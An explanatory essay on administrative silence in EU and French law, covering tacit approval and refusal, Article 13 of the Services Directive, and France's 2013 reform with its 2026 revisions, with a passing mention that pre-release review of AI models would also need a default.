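# When administrative silence means approval: EU services law, France's 2013 reform and the review of dangerous AI

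## What the law can do when an authority does not answer

Administrative silence is an authority's failure to answer an application within the period the law sets. A legislature can decide in advance whether silence counts as approval, counts as refusal, or leaves the application open until a court makes the authority decide. The outcome that the law attaches to silence is the default, and the time an authority has before the default applies is the review period. A proposal for an outside body to examine AI models before release also needs a default in case the examiner runs late, but most of the experience with defaults comes from more ordinary permits.

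A woman who wants to open a travel agency in Latvia has to register before she can trade. If the review period ends without a reply, her registration counts as granted and she can open. In ACA-Europe's *The judge and inert administration. Administrative discretionary power* (2023), a questionnaire for a seminar of Europe's supreme administrative courts, the Latvian respondents list the registration of travel agents and tour operators among about 20 services for which silence counts as approval. Silence in Latvia otherwise counts as a refusal, including for education services, which the government thought unsuitable for the more generous rule. Other countries' rules would treat the same application differently.

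### One file, three outcomes

The simplest response is to give the silence no legal effect and let the applicant sue over the authority's failure to make a decision it owes her. German law does this unless a special statute deems the permit granted. The applicant then has no approval and, as the German respondent to ACA-Europe points out, no refusal to challenge. After a reasonable wait of at least three months, she can ask a court for the permit itself or for an order that the authority decide either way. The court can decide in the authority's place only if the law leaves the authority no discretion.

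British courts can similarly issue a mandatory order, which compels a public body to do its duty. The order is weaker against delay because the UK has no general time limit for administrative decisions. Where no statute sets a deadline, the authority only has to act within a reasonable time, and the British respondents to ACA-Europe note that a shortage of resources can count in its favour when a court decides what was reasonable.

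EU law provides a weaker remedy against the EU's own institutions. Under Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, an applicant must first call on the institution to act and then wait two months before suing. If she wins, the court declares that the institution failed to act, but it cannot issue an injunction. Athanasiadou and Eliantonio (2020), in *Silence of the EU authorities*, searched the EU court's database up to the end of 2018 and found 263 such cases, of which 13 succeeded. This low success rate is weak evidence about permit applicants, because the vast majority of the cases dismissed as manifestly inadmissible concerned matters on which the Commission had no duty to act, typically complaints asking it to pursue a member state.

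Tacit refusal is the rule that silence counts as a rejection, which the applicant can then challenge. It restricts her right to trade no more than a rule that gives silence no effect, since under either rule she still cannot open once the deadline passes. But tacit refusal gives her a dated decision. Where French law treats silence as a refusal, she has two months from that date to go to court, and she need only prove when she filed her application. The court can annul the refusal and order the authority to grant the request or decide afresh by a fixed date, with a financial penalty for further delay, according to the French respondents in ACA-Europe's *Le juge et l'administration inerte. Le pouvoir discrétionnaire administratif* (2023).

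France adopted tacit refusal for the applicant's benefit. The law committee's report in the Sénat's *L'administration au service des usagers* (2021) traces it to a gap in the courts' powers. French administrative judges never developed an action against the mere absence of a decision, so a citizen whom an office ignored had nothing to challenge in court. In the nineteenth century the judges therefore began to treat silence, after a set time, as a decision. The gap still matters when the government is late with a decree that a statute needs to take effect. Nobody can sue over the missing decree directly. A citizen has to ask the prime minister for it, wait for an express or tacit refusal, and then challenge that refusal in court.

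The drawback of a refusal by silence is that it comes without reasons. In *Question écrite n° 56433*, a written question to the French government in 2005, the Socialist deputy Kléber Mesquida complained that the administration turned down hundreds of thousands of files a year this way, a figure for which he gave no source, and left people unable to tell whether their requests had any merit. The minister conceded that a tacit refusal gives no reasons but replied that it was indispensable because it gave people something to challenge. Applicants can ask for the reasons afterwards, but the minister did not expect this to help much, since an official who ignores a request will probably ignore a request for reasons too.

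Tacit approval, also called deemed approval, tacit authorisation or silence-is-consent, is the rule that an application counts as granted if the authority does not answer in time. Under this rule, the travel agent can start trading as soon as the review period ends. In Latvia she needs no confirmation, though a bank or a landlord might want to see one. In France and Germany she can obtain a written certificate. The German respondent says the resulting permit is fully valid and can be annulled only on the same conditions as one granted expressly.

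Tacit approval therefore shifts the burden of acting from the applicant to the authority. An applicant faced with a tacit refusal or a failure to act has to go to court, whereas one with a tacit approval can start work, and an authority that changes its mind must find legal grounds for undoing the approval. According to the summary in ACA-Europe's *Seminar in Riga on 27 April 2023* (2023), how far an authority may depart from its earlier tacit decision was one of the points the judges discussed at greatest length.

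### Permission and notification

Everything so far assumes an authorisation scheme, which requires an official decision before an activity may begin. Some laws require only a notification, or declaration. The person tells the authority what she is about to do and may then begin, at once or after a short wait, without any decision. If the travel agent only had to notify the authority, its silence would be normal and would not be a failure.

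A waiting period makes notification hard to distinguish from tacit approval. For certain wind turbines in Scotland, work can start 28 days after the planning authority receives the application, unless the authority has given notice that the project needs formal approval. The British respondents to ACA-Europe call this a notification but also give it as an example of tacit approval. Similarly, under EU staff rules, an official who wants to publish something about the Union's work must inform her superiors, and if they do not object within 30 working days, the rules treat them as having no objection.

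A usable way to tell a notification system from an authorisation scheme is to ask whether the law expects a decision on every file or only on those the authority selects. In the turbine case, the authority is meant to let most files through without responding and stop the few that worry it. In an authorisation scheme, the authority owes every applicant an examination, and tacit approval applies when it fails to carry one out. The distinction matters most when staff are short. A notification system can run on a small staff because its designers expected most files to get no response. When a licensing office is too small for its caseload and its silence counts as approval, it gradually becomes a notification system, although no legislature chose that.

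### The two errors

A default can let a bad application through or hold up a good one. If the authority has not examined the file, the same default must apply to sound and unsound applications, so lawmakers can choose which of these errors to risk but cannot rule out both.

A bad approval mainly harms third parties, meaning people affected by the decision other than the applicant and the authority. For a travel agency, these are customers who pay for holidays that never take place, and for a building, they are the neighbours. Competitors can also lose. The Sénat committee describes an applicant who obtains an undeserved right because an office mislaid her file, while someone with a similar request is correctly refused on time.

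Third parties also have difficulty defending themselves, because it is hard to learn of a decision that nobody wrote down. Time limits can ease this problem or make it worse. Latvian law gives a person who was not notified of a decision one month to challenge it from the day she learns of it, up to a year after it takes effect. According to the German respondent, the time limit runs from when the tacit permit comes into being, so a neighbour's time to object may start before she has heard of the permit.

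When an authority delays a good application, the applicant loses money, for example by paying rent on an office she cannot open. The customers she would have served also lose out, though less visibly. The applicant usually has to bear her own loss. British law does not generally award damages for an authority's breach of public law, and in Latvia she must show a significant infringement of her rights before she can claim. Her one advantage over the injured third party is that she knows she has been harmed.

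Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 applications to run a travel agency go unanswered and 5 of them come from people who should not run one. Tacit approval lets in those 5, while tacit refusal delays the 95 sound applicants. Approval then does less harm overall if one bad agency does less than 19 times the harm that delay does to one sound applicant (95 divided by 5). In general, tacit approval is the less harmful default when *pH* is smaller than (1 − *p*)*D*, where *p* is the share of bad applications among the unanswered ones, *H* is the harm from approving a bad one and *D* is the loss from delaying a good one. This comparison leaves out, among other things, whether a payment to one group can make up for an injury to another, and whether the authority can still stop a bad agency before it does harm.

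*p* is hard to estimate because it covers only the unanswered files, which may not resemble the rest. The Latvian respondents attribute delays mostly to a lack of staff or poor organisation. If that is the cause, the unanswered files are probably a fair sample of all files. The French respondents also mention complex procedures that take a long time, in which case the files that run out of time may be the doubtful ones. If one in five of them is bad instead of one in twenty, the tolerable ratio of harm to delay falls from 19 to 4.

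### Why most countries use both defaults

In the introduction to the 2023 questionnaire, ACA-Europe observes that most legal systems combine tacit refusal and tacit approval in various ways. Dragos, Kovač and Tolsma, in the 2020 comparative volume *The Sound of Silence in European Administrative Law*, go further and say that no system uses only one of the two, and that the exceptions to a country's general rule sometimes outnumber the cases under it. ACA-Europe's "most" is safer, because the German respondent reports no tacit refusal, only tacit approval in a few fields and court action everywhere else. Still, no respondent from Latvia, France, Germany or the UK describes a country that handles every unanswered application in the same way.

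Silence can count as approval when someone needs permission to do something herself, but not when she needs the authority to pay her compensation or give her a document. The Sénat committee treats this as an insurmountable limit of tacit approval, and EU law makes a similar distinction. If an EU institution does not reply to a citizen's second, confirmatory request for a document, its silence counts as a refusal that she can challenge in court. If the Commission neither rules on a notified company merger nor opens a formal investigation within 25 working days, the merger counts as cleared.

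Otherwise, whether silence counts as approval depends on what is at stake. Athanasiadou and Eliantonio find that EU legislation provides for tacit approval where someone seeks permission for an action that carries no risk to human health or the environment. For new medicines, genetically modified crops and pesticides, it treats silence as neither approval nor refusal. Latvian ministries considered, service by service, whether tacit approval would conflict with the public interest, and put private detectives, dealers in precious metals and travel agents in the same category.

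Hazard does not explain everything, though. Germany has introduced tacit approval in fields that include chemical laboratories and the import of infectious material, according to its respondent to ACA-Europe, who does not explain the choice. A legislature can also partly avoid the dilemma for renewals. In Britain, if the owner of a sex shop applies to renew its licence in time, the licence stays in force until the authority decides, so silence preserves a business that an official has already examined.

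History accounts for some of the mixture too. Latvia took over tacit approval mainly because of EU law and laid it on top of a general rule of refusal. France had the two together long before its reform, since building permits came by silence at a time when almost everything else failed by it. The main dates are these:

- **1864:** a French imperial decree establishes tacit refusal, after four months of silence.
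- **2000:** the French law on citizens' rights in their relations with the administration shortens the four months to two.
- **2006:** the EU adopts the Services Directive, whose Article 13 makes tacit approval the default for permits to provide services, subject to exceptions.
- **2013:** France reverses its general rule, from refusal to approval.

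## The case for approval by default: Article 13 of the Services Directive

The EU's case for tacit approval starts from trade between member states. The European Parliament and Council adopted *Directive 2006/123/EC* (2006), usually called the Services Directive, to make it easier to set up a service business, above all in another member state. Services accounted for about 70% of output and jobs in most member states, and the legislators thought national barriers kept small and medium-sized firms in particular from expanding abroad. In recital 43, one of the numbered paragraphs that give their reasons, they complained of long or open-ended waits for an answer, duplicate procedures, excessive fees and the arbitrary use of official powers. Their remedy was to require permits only where essential and to treat silence as approval after a set time.

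Delay can keep a foreign firm out almost as well as a ban, and the discrimination is harder to prove. A court would strike down a Latvian rule that barred Lithuanian travel agents, but if a Latvian office took nine months over their applications, each applicant would have to show that it had treated her worse than a local, while she paid rent on an empty shop. The European Commission's *Handbook on implementation of the services directive* (2022 copy), written for governments before the rules took effect, warned that long and opaque procedures leave room for arbitrary and discriminatory decisions. Automatic approval after a missed deadline avoids the problem of proof, since the foreign applicant receives her permit whatever the reason for the silence.

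It also seems fair that the authority should bear the consequences of its silence, because it can approve or refuse the application on any working day. Once the applicant has submitted every document, she can speed up the answer only by going to court.

But tacit approval puts only part of the burden on officials, since the customers of a bad agency still bear the loss. The rule pressures officials only to the extent that they or their ministers care about that loss.

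The Commission's *Handbook* responds to the worry that officials would have to approve applications unread. It points out that each state sets the review period to allow enough time for an examination, that the period starts only when the file is complete, and that the authority can extend it once in difficult cases. So an authority that is still silent at the end has had enough time and a chance to ask for more. This reasoning works less well for an office with a backlog than for a single difficult file, because a period long enough to examine one application may be far too short when 200 others are ahead of it.

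### Which permits the rule covers

Article 2 excludes many sectors from the Directive altogether: healthcare, financial services, transport, electronic communications, audiovisual services, gambling, temporary work agencies, private security, and notaries and bailiffs. It also excludes taxation, the exercise of official authority, non-economic public services, and social services such as childcare and social housing when the state provides them or entrusts them to others.

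The Directive excludes finance because it already had its own EU legislation, and gambling because states regulate it for reasons of public policy and consumer protection. The healthcare exclusion covers services that health professionals provide to patients to assess, maintain or restore their health, where national law reserves the activity to a regulated profession. It applies to both public and private care, inside or outside a hospital. A firm that does a hospital's accounts is therefore not exempt merely because of its client.

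Even with its exclusions, the Services Directive covers about 65% of service activities and around 45% of the EU's output and employment, according to the European Commission's *Detailed information on the implementation of Directive 2006/123/EC* (2012). The Commission's staff published this review two and a half years after the deadline for national laws. The legislators' examples of covered services include travel agencies, architects, estate agents, car rental and tour guides. A government can apply Article 13 faithfully to all of these without deciding what silence should mean for a surgeon, a bank or an airline. The evidence on how the rule works therefore comes from a set of services that leaves out several of the riskier ones.

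Ordinary planning rules and building standards also fall outside the Directive when they bind businesses and private individuals in the same way. Article 13 belongs to the chapter on establishment, which means setting up a lasting base in a country. It applies equally to a Latvian or a Lithuanian who opens an agency in Riga, but a Lithuanian who serves Latvian customers temporarily from Vilnius relies on a different chapter.

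For the services within its scope, a state must first justify having a permit at all. Article 9 allows an authorisation scheme only if it meets these conditions:

- It does not discriminate against the provider.
- An overriding reason relating to the public interest justifies the need for it.
- No less restrictive measure would achieve the aim, in particular because an inspection after the business opens would come too late to be effective.

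An overriding reason relating to the public interest is a ground that the EU's Court of Justice accepts for restricting free movement. The Directive's list includes public health, public safety, consumer protection and the environment, but also intellectual property and cultural policy, and the Court can add to it.

The Commission expected many permits to fail this test. Its *Handbook on implementation of the services directive* advised that states could often abolish a permit, or replace it with monitoring or a simple declaration. A declaration is not an authorisation scheme if the provider can start work straight away, but it is one if she must first wait to see whether the authority reacts, even where officials expect to let nearly every file through.

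Article 13 fits awkwardly with Article 9, which allows a permit requirement only where a later inspection would not be enough. If the authority does not respond to an application in time, Article 13 lets the business open without a prior inspection. A critic could conclude that silence should never count as approval for any permit that Article 9 allows.

The wording partly supports this critic, because overriding reasons relating to the public interest can justify both requiring a permit and departing from tacit approval. But if the same reason were enough for both, a state could depart every time and the default would never apply. The more sensible reading is that a state must explain separately why officials should check applications in advance and why it would be too dangerous to let an occasional unchecked one through. For example, a government might want to see proof of a travel agent's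 insurance before she takes customers' money, but still accept that tacit approval will let a few uninsured agencies operate, because it can close them when it finds them.

### Article 13, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraphs 1 and 2 require a state to make its procedure clear, accessible and public in advance, and to guarantee applicants an objective and impartial examination. The procedure must not deter applicants or unduly delay the service, and the fees may not exceed what the procedure costs.

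Paragraph 3 requires the authority to process an application as quickly as possible and, in any event, within a reasonable period that the state has fixed and published in advance. The Directive does not set a number of days. The *Handbook on implementation of the services directive* ties the length to the complexity of the procedure and the issues, so different permits can have different periods. A government that disliked tacit approval could weaken it by setting very long periods, limited only by the requirement that they be reasonable.

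The period starts once the applicant has submitted all the documentation, so she cannot send in a bare form and wait for the deadline to pass. A slow authority can also use this rule to gain time, since each missing document postpones the start. Under paragraph 6, the authority must tell her as quickly as possible what else she needs to supply and how this may affect the period. The paragraph sets no fixed deadline for this and does not limit the number of requests. The duty to publish clear requirements protects her more, because it lets her show that she had already sent everything on the list.

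Paragraph 3 also allows one extension, for a limited time, when "the complexity of the issue" justifies it. The authority must give its reasons and notify the applicant of the extension and its length before the original period ends. On the plain wording, an authority cannot extend a deadline because it is short of staff or has fallen behind, since neither makes a file complex. The Latvian respondents to ACA-Europe blamed delays mainly on staffing and poor organisation, so this restriction probably matters a good deal in practice.

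Under paragraph 4, an authorisation counts as granted if the authority has not responded within the original or extended period. States may put "different arrangements" in place where overriding reasons relating to the public interest, including a legitimate interest of third parties, justify them. In recital 63, the European Parliament and Council gave tacit refusal as an example, provided that the applicant can challenge it in court. The Commission gave activities with a potentially lasting effect on the environment as an example of a field suited to different arrangements.

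The Directive does not define a third party's legitimate interest. A customer's need to protect prepaid money or a neighbour's need for sleep would seem to qualify. A business's wish for fewer competitors probably would not, because the Court of Justice does not accept economic aims, such as protecting one group of traders, as grounds for restricting the freedom to set up a business. The *Handbook* cites this case law to explain why states may not require proof of market demand for a permit.

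Tacit refusal is also difficult to reconcile with Article 10, which requires an authority to give full reasons for any decision other than a grant. The Commission insisted in the *Handbook* that this duty still applies when a state departs from tacit approval, but a refusal by silence gives no reasons. One way to reconcile the two is to treat the silent refusal as a way for the applicant to go to court, while the authority still owes her a reasoned answer.

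Tacit approval also works badly where only a few permits are available. If five people apply to run the same stretch of beach, silence cannot sensibly count as approval for all of them. Where natural resources or technical capacity are scarce, Article 12 requires an impartial and public selection procedure and permits that last for a limited time.

Paragraph 5 requires the authority to acknowledge an application as quickly as possible and to state the review period, the available means of redress and, where it applies, that silence will count as approval. Once the deadline has passed, the applicant can show this letter to a landlord or a bank. But an office that loses her file may never send the letter, and Article 13 sets no penalty for that failure. Paragraph 7 adds only that the authority must tell the applicant as quickly as possible if it rejects her application for breaking the procedural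 rules.

### From complete file to permit

Suppose a state sets a period of 60 calendar days for registering travel agents, starting the day after the file is complete. An agent applies on 1 March but forgets her proof of insurance.

| Date | What happens | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | She applies without the proof of insurance | The period does not start, and the authority must promptly ask for the document |
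| 15 March | She sends it | The file is complete and the 60 days begin |
| 10 May | The authority notifies her of a 30-day extension and gives its reasons | The notice is in time, because the original period runs to 14 May |
| 13 June | The extended period ends without an answer | The authority has missed its last day to respond |
| 14 June | She has still heard nothing | Her authorisation counts as granted |

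If the authority had sent the extension notice on 15 May, it would have been a day too late, and she would already have had her permit. The authority also cannot extend the period again in June. It can still refuse her on 12 June if it gives full reasons, which she can then challenge. A refusal on 20 June would come too late, because she would already have the permit.

Her authorisation generally has no end date under Article 11, though a state may revoke it when she no longer meets the conditions. "No longer" fits an agent who lets her insurance lapse better than one who never had any, so the second case depends largely on national rules about withdrawing permits.

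Under Article 10, an authorisation is normally valid across the whole country. The Commission's *Handbook on implementation of the services directive* gives the example of a debt collector, who should not normally need a second permit once one local authority has approved him. Combined with tacit approval, this means that an applicant can gain access to the whole country because one local authority missed its deadline. A state can require a separate permit for each location where an overriding reason justifies it, and the Commission thought this would normally be the case for shops and other physical premises.

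### How governments adopted the rule

Member states had until 28 December 2009 to implement the Directive. In 2012, the European Commission found that most had put tacit approval into the general law that implemented it. Germany, Portugal, Romania, Slovenia and Spain had put it in other general legislation, such as their codes of administrative procedure. Italy had made tacit approval a general principle of its administrative law before it implemented the Directive.

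These general laws differ in force. In Estonia, Finland, Ireland and Latvia, the general rule should apply unless the law for a particular sector says otherwise. In Austria, the Czech Republic, Germany, Romania and Slovakia, it is only a principle, and has no effect on a permit until the legislature writes it into the law for that sector. In Italy, the regions are responsible for many permits and had not adopted the principle consistently. Although most states adopted the rule in their statutes, applicants could therefore obtain fewer permits through silence than this suggests.

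Denmark, France and Sweden had no general rule and, as far as the Commission could tell, applied tacit approval only partly or not at all. Sweden had amended the law in very few sectors. The Commission found several Danish laws without tacit approval, including some on construction and crafts. France already applied tacit approval in individual fields, including the registration of travel agents and tour operators and permits for modelling agencies.

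The staff review was for information and did not state the Commission's official position. According to the review, departures from approval by default should be exceptional, rest on overriding reasons relating to the public interest, and not be decided case by case, and any state that had broken Article 13(4) should correct the breach as a priority.

If officials could decide case by case whether silence meant approval, an official who missed a deadline could avoid approving the application by declaring that silence meant refusal in that case. Applicants could not plan around the deadline, and the authority could not truthfully tell them, when acknowledging their applications, what silence would mean. Luxembourg avoids this problem by listing in its general law the fields where tacit approval does not apply, including waste management, so applicants can check whether it applies to them before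 they file.

In the Netherlands, the tacit decision takes effect on the third day after the deadline expires. In the example above, the travel agent's permit would take effect on 16 June instead of 14 June.

The United Kingdom, then a member state, copied Article 13 closely. Under regulation 19 of *The Provision of Services Regulations 2009*, the authority must make the processing period public in advance. The period runs from when the file is complete, and the authority can extend it once if it notifies the applicant in time and gives reasons. The Directive grants approval by default "failing a response", while the British regulations grant it when the authority fails "to process the application". This difference could matter if an authority sends a letter saying only that the file is under review. The letter might count as a response, but it would be hard to argue that the authority had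 processed the application.

The UK kept the rule when it left the EU. The British respondents to ACA-Europe confirmed in 2023 that it remained in force and said that no particular problems had emerged. However, tacit refusal is more common in the UK's legal system, and the respondents had too little case law to say why authorities miss deadlines. Their answer may mean that the rule works smoothly, or that few applicants rely on it in court.

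In the 2012 review, the European Commission also forecast that the reforms states had already made under the Directive would add about 0.8% to the EU's GDP, mostly within five to ten years. The calculation included tacit approval, but its contribution cannot be separated out. The economists scored each restriction as kept, abolished or eased, and treated every easing as a 20% reduction, whether it came from tacit approval or from some other simplification. They also had to rely on value judgements to turn laws into numbers. The forecast supports the general claim that barriers to services are costly, but it is very weak evidence for any particular default.

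### Assessments and proposals in 2025 and 2026

Article 13 remains in force, and the complaint that led to it persists. The European Court of Auditors, the EU's spending watchdog, found in its 2026 audit *Single market for services* that the Commission had not done enough to remove barriers. It cited the Commission's estimate that about 60% of the barriers identified in 2002 remained 20 years later. The Commission agreed in its reply that the single market for services was far from complete, according to The Brussels Times' *EU audit*.

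The auditors also found that the Commission had not kept up with its duty to report on the Directive every three years. In 2021 it published a survey of barriers, which showed a small decrease in almost all sectors between 2006 and 2017. But the survey recorded only whether a restriction existed, not whether it was justified, so it cannot be used to tell which exceptions to tacit approval are well founded.

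None of the auditors' five recommendations concerns approval by default. They want any revision of the Directive that the Commission proposes to define more clearly when new national requirements are proportionate and how states must notify them. The Commission's 2025 single market strategy contains 55 actions, including a proposal on construction services planned for the end of 2026. If the system for notifying new national requirements does not improve, the Commission also intends to propose a Single Market Barriers Prevention Act by 2027. The auditors thought the strategy lacked ambition. They observed that directives such as the Services Directive take years to reach national law and leave states wide discretion. In 2012 the Commission had likewise found that tacit approval varied between states.

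The argument from delay has more recently influenced the recognition of professional qualifications across borders. An older directive governs that subject and takes precedence over the Services Directive, so Article 13 does not apply where the older rules do. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Skills portability initiative* (2026) reports that a Commission assessment in February 2026 found recognition procedures complex and lengthy. In September the Commission proposed strict deadlines and digital wallets to speed them up (Basem, *EU Proposes Faster Professional Qualification Recognition*, 2026). How much a strict deadline helps an architect or a nurse who wants to work abroad depends on what happens when an authority misses it.

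## France's reversal of 2013 and how it works

France had no general rule of tacit approval when the European Commission reviewed the Services Directive in 2012. In 2013 it adopted one that was much broader than Article 13 of the directive required. The rule applies to requests for many kinds of individual decision, whether or not the applicant wants to sell a service.

On 28 March 2013, President François Hollande promised a "choc de simplification", a rapid cut in red tape. On 16 May he announced that an authority's silence would mean approval, and ministers then added the change to a bill already before Parliament. The Sénat's *Simplification des relations entre l'administration et les citoyens* (2013), the record of the upper house's debate on 16 July, gives the ministers' reasons and the senators' doubts.

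### The amendment of July 2013

The bill authorised the government to write rules itself, by ordinance, on matters such as electronic applications and a new code of administrative procedure. Marylise Lebranchu, the minister for reform of the State, added the reversal as a two-page amendment. The Senate adopted the amendment, which the Green senator Hélène Lipietz said the government had tabled that morning.

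Lebranchu told the senators that silence already meant approval in nearly 400 procedures, under an exception in the law of 2000. Builders, landowners who wanted to clear woodland and firms that wanted to put staff on short-time work could get permission this way. But these procedures were a small minority, and she wanted silence to mean approval as a general rule.

Her reasons were mainly economic. She argued that the government had a duty to simplify dealings with officials when they held back business, for the sake of firms' competitiveness and everyone's well-being. Hugues Portelli, who reported on the bill for the law committee, was more interested in the effect on officials. He said the existing rule followed the logic of litigation, and that reversing it would push the administration to act. An official who does nothing now approves the application instead of refusing it, and may have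 to answer for the result.

Nobody in the recorded debate estimated how many requests went unanswered or what the delays cost, so the senators were voting largely on principle. Several supporters of the reversal doubted that public offices could cope. Christian Favier called it real progress but asked what resources officials would have to examine files, and he did not want requests approved simply because of a bottleneck. Jean-Claude Requier worried about consistency between decisions, and Philippe Bas interjected that the rule might create unlawful decisions. Jean-Jacques Hyest favoured the reversal partly because he was annoyed with the State's heritage architects, complaining that their doctrine changed with each new architect.

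Favier's worry seems the most serious, since Portelli's goad does little for an office that has more files than it can read.

The reversal also means that a minister now needs an exception from the general rule if she wants silence to mean refusal in a particular procedure, whereas before she needed one if she wanted it to mean approval. Lipietz would have kept refusal as the general rule and listed the exceptions to it. The two designs could give the same results if both lists of exceptions were complete. But if everyone forgot to list a procedure, silence now means the application is approved, whereas under the old rule it was refused.

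The law of 12 November 2013 gave State services one year to prepare, and local authorities and social security bodies two years. Tacit approval therefore became the general rule on 12 November 2014 for the State and on 12 November 2015 for local authorities. The July amendment also proposed allowing the government to rewrite, by ordinance and within twelve months, any statutes that expressly treated silence as refusal.

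Portelli and a fellow senator, Jean-Pierre Sueur, examined the results in *Bilan d'application de la loi n° 2013-1005 du 12 novembre 2013* (2015). They judged the reversal the most complex of the law's seven measures to carry out. It affected many procedures at once, and officials had worked on the opposite assumption since 1864.

### Which requests silence can grant

The rule now stands in Article L. 231-1 of the code on relations between the public and the administration, which the government enacted by ordinance in 2015. If an authority does not answer a request for two months, its silence counts as acceptance. The request must meet several conditions, which the July amendment set out:

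- It must seek an individual decision. A resident who asks the mayor to change the parking rules for a whole town cannot obtain new rules by waiting.
- A statute or regulation must provide for the procedure. Otherwise people could invent requests and obtain whatever nobody got round to refusing.
- It must not be a complaint or an administrative appeal. An applicant whom an office has just turned down could otherwise appeal to the same office and win through its silence.
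- It must not be financial, so a request for a grant does not qualify. The government can make exceptions by decree for social security.
- It must not come from an official about her own employment.

If a request fails one of these conditions, two months' silence counts as a refusal. The same applies where the government has made an exception by decree, for example to protect public order.

The amendment also allowed the government to set a longer or shorter period by decree where a procedure was urgent or complex. Unlike Article 13 of the Services Directive, it did not let officials extend the period for a single complex file. An official who still has doubts about a file in the last week therefore has a reason to refuse it, even if another month of work would have resolved those doubts.

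Few applicants could work out which default applies to them. The amendment therefore provided for a list of every procedure in which silence means approval, published on a website run by the prime minister's office. The list would name the authority responsible for each procedure and give the length of the period. Portelli and Sueur also wanted a list of the procedures in which silence still means refusal, and a practical guide to the rule. With only the first list, an applicant who cannot find her procedure cannot tell whether silence means refusal or the ministry left the procedure out by mistake.

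### How a sports club obtains accreditation by silence

Portelli and Sueur cite the accreditation of sports clubs, university enrolment and special fishing permits as examples of the rule. Suppose a club posts its application for accreditation to the town hall on 1 March, but the town hall does not handle accreditations and the right office receives it only on 10 March. The two months start on 10 March, because the period for tacit approval starts only when the competent authority receives the request. In Portelli and Sueur's example from drinks licensing, a person who needs a certain approval has to apply to the prefect, the State's local representative, so a letter to the mayor does not start the period.

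Unlike the period for tacit approval, the period for a tacit refusal begins when the first office receives the request, even if it is the wrong office. The difference makes some sense, because an early start lets a refused applicant go to court sooner, while for approvals it would give the competent office less time to examine the file. A proposal in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, would have started both periods when the request reached the competent authority and made applicants responsible for identifying that authority. Parliament kept the difference when it revised the rules in 2026.

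On 20 March the office tells the club that its statutes are missing. The two months now run from the day the office receives them. If the club delivers them on 1 April, it will have its accreditation on 1 June unless the office decides before then.

Lipietz thought officials would abuse this rule. As a lawyer, she had represented people whom office after office had turned away over missing documents. She told the Sénat that a few days before the deadline, the authority would notice that something was missing and start a new period, then notice something else when that period ended. The amendment did not limit how often an authority could do this, and neither does Article 13 of the Services Directive.

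On 1 June the club has its accreditation but no document to prove it. Under what is now Article L. 232-3 of the code, it can ask the authority for a certificate confirming the tacit approval. But it has to ask the same office that has just ignored it, and the 2013 amendment set no time limit for the reply. In the meantime, the club can assemble its own proof from the official list, which shows that silence counts as approval, and a dated receipt from the competent office. Because the office had asked for the club's missing statutes, the club also needs proof of the day it delivered them.

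Outsiders may learn of the request before the club gets its answer. If an authority would have to publicise an express approval, Article L. 232-2 requires it to publish the request, along with the date on which it will be approved if the authority has not replied. A neighbour who thinks the club unsuitable can then write to the office in May, while it can still refuse. If the notice came only in June, he would have to challenge a right the club already held. But the authority does not have to publish the request if an express decision would need no publicity, and an office that has lost the file will not publish anything about it.

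A neighbour who learns of the accreditation can challenge it in court. Because there is no written decision, he has to find out when the approval arose and show from the club's circumstances that the club did not qualify for it.

The authority may also want to undo an approval it gave by silence. Suppose an official finds the file in July and sees that the club never met the conditions. French law distinguishes between withdrawing a decision, which cancels it from the beginning, and repealing it, which ends it only for the future. If the authority withdraws the accreditation, the club is treated as never having had it, and anything the club obtained because it was accredited is in doubt.

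Lipietz wanted the amendment to specify the time limits for withdrawal, but Lebranchu replied that Article 23 of the law of 2000 already did so. In the same debate, the senators voted to let the government simplify the rules on repeal as well as withdrawal when it wrote the new code. Yves Détraigne warned that changing these time limits was serious because people's lives depended on them. A short limit lets the club hire a coach without worrying that it will lose its status. But if the limit runs from the day the approval arises, an office that has mislaid the file can miss the deadline without noticing.

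### The simplification law of 2026

In April 2024 the government introduced a bill to simplify economic life, and members of both houses used it to reopen the rules on silence. The bill grew from 28 articles to 64 in the Senate and 134 in the National Assembly, though the deputies had deleted 46 of those, according to the chairman of the joint committee that negotiated the final text (Naegelen, Travert and colleagues, 2026, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission mixte paritaire*). The two houses passed a shorter version in mid-April 2026.

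The Senate had inserted an article revising several rules on tacit approval and tacit refusal. In March 2025 the government cut back the article in committee, saying in *Amendement n° CS1346* (Assemblée nationale, 2025) that it wanted to balance officials' efficiency with the satisfaction of the people they serve.

What remained became Article 9 of the text that Parliament passed, the Sénat's *Projet de loi de simplification de la vie économique* (2026). It deals with three of the weaknesses in the sports club's position:

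- An authority could no longer delay the start of the two months over a missing document if it already had the document or could get it directly from another public body that had to make it available.
- An authority that has to publish a request for the benefit of third parties would have to do so within 15 days of receiving it.
- An authority would have 15 days to issue a certificate of tacit approval after the applicant asked for one.

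The change on missing documents partly answers Lipietz's objection. An office could still ask the club for its statutes if no other public body could supply them, but it could not delay the file over a document it already held. The limit on publication would give third parties about six weeks to object before silence granted the request. It is less certain that the certificate will become easier to get, because Article 9 sets no penalty for an authority that misses the 15-day deadline. An applicant could point to a clear breach but might still have to go to court to get the certificate.

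Article 8 extended tacit approval to one more kind of tax ruling, an advance answer that binds the tax authority. An owner who plans to give away all or part of a business can ask the authority to agree to an estimate of its value. According to an explanation of the earlier rules in the Assemblée nationale, silence already counted as approval for several other rulings. For a valuation, however, the authority had six months to reply, and its silence did not count as agreement. For micro, small and medium-sized firms, Article 8 treats silence at the end of the period as agreement to the estimate. The Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi de simplification de la vie économique* (2025), an earlier version of the bill, would have given the authority only three months and required it to give reasons.

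A valuation differs from a permit because the applicant chooses the figure. If an owner values her firm at €1 million and the tax authority doesn't reply, that figure stands, even if an inspector would have said €1.5 million. This gives honest owners certainty, but it also gives owners a reason to submit low estimates and hope that nobody checks. The tax authority can protect itself by examining the largest claims first, which is easier than guessing which requests are suspicious.

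Opposition and centrist deputies referred the law to the Constitutional Council, which reviews statutes before they take effect. On 21 May 2026 the Council struck down 23 of the 84 articles entirely and two in part, according to the CNGTC's *Loi de simplification de la vie économique*, an article in the bulletin of France's commercial court registrars. Many of these had nothing to do with the government's original bill, and the constitution requires provisions added by members to have at least an indirect link to that text. The government published what remained as the law of 26 May 2026.

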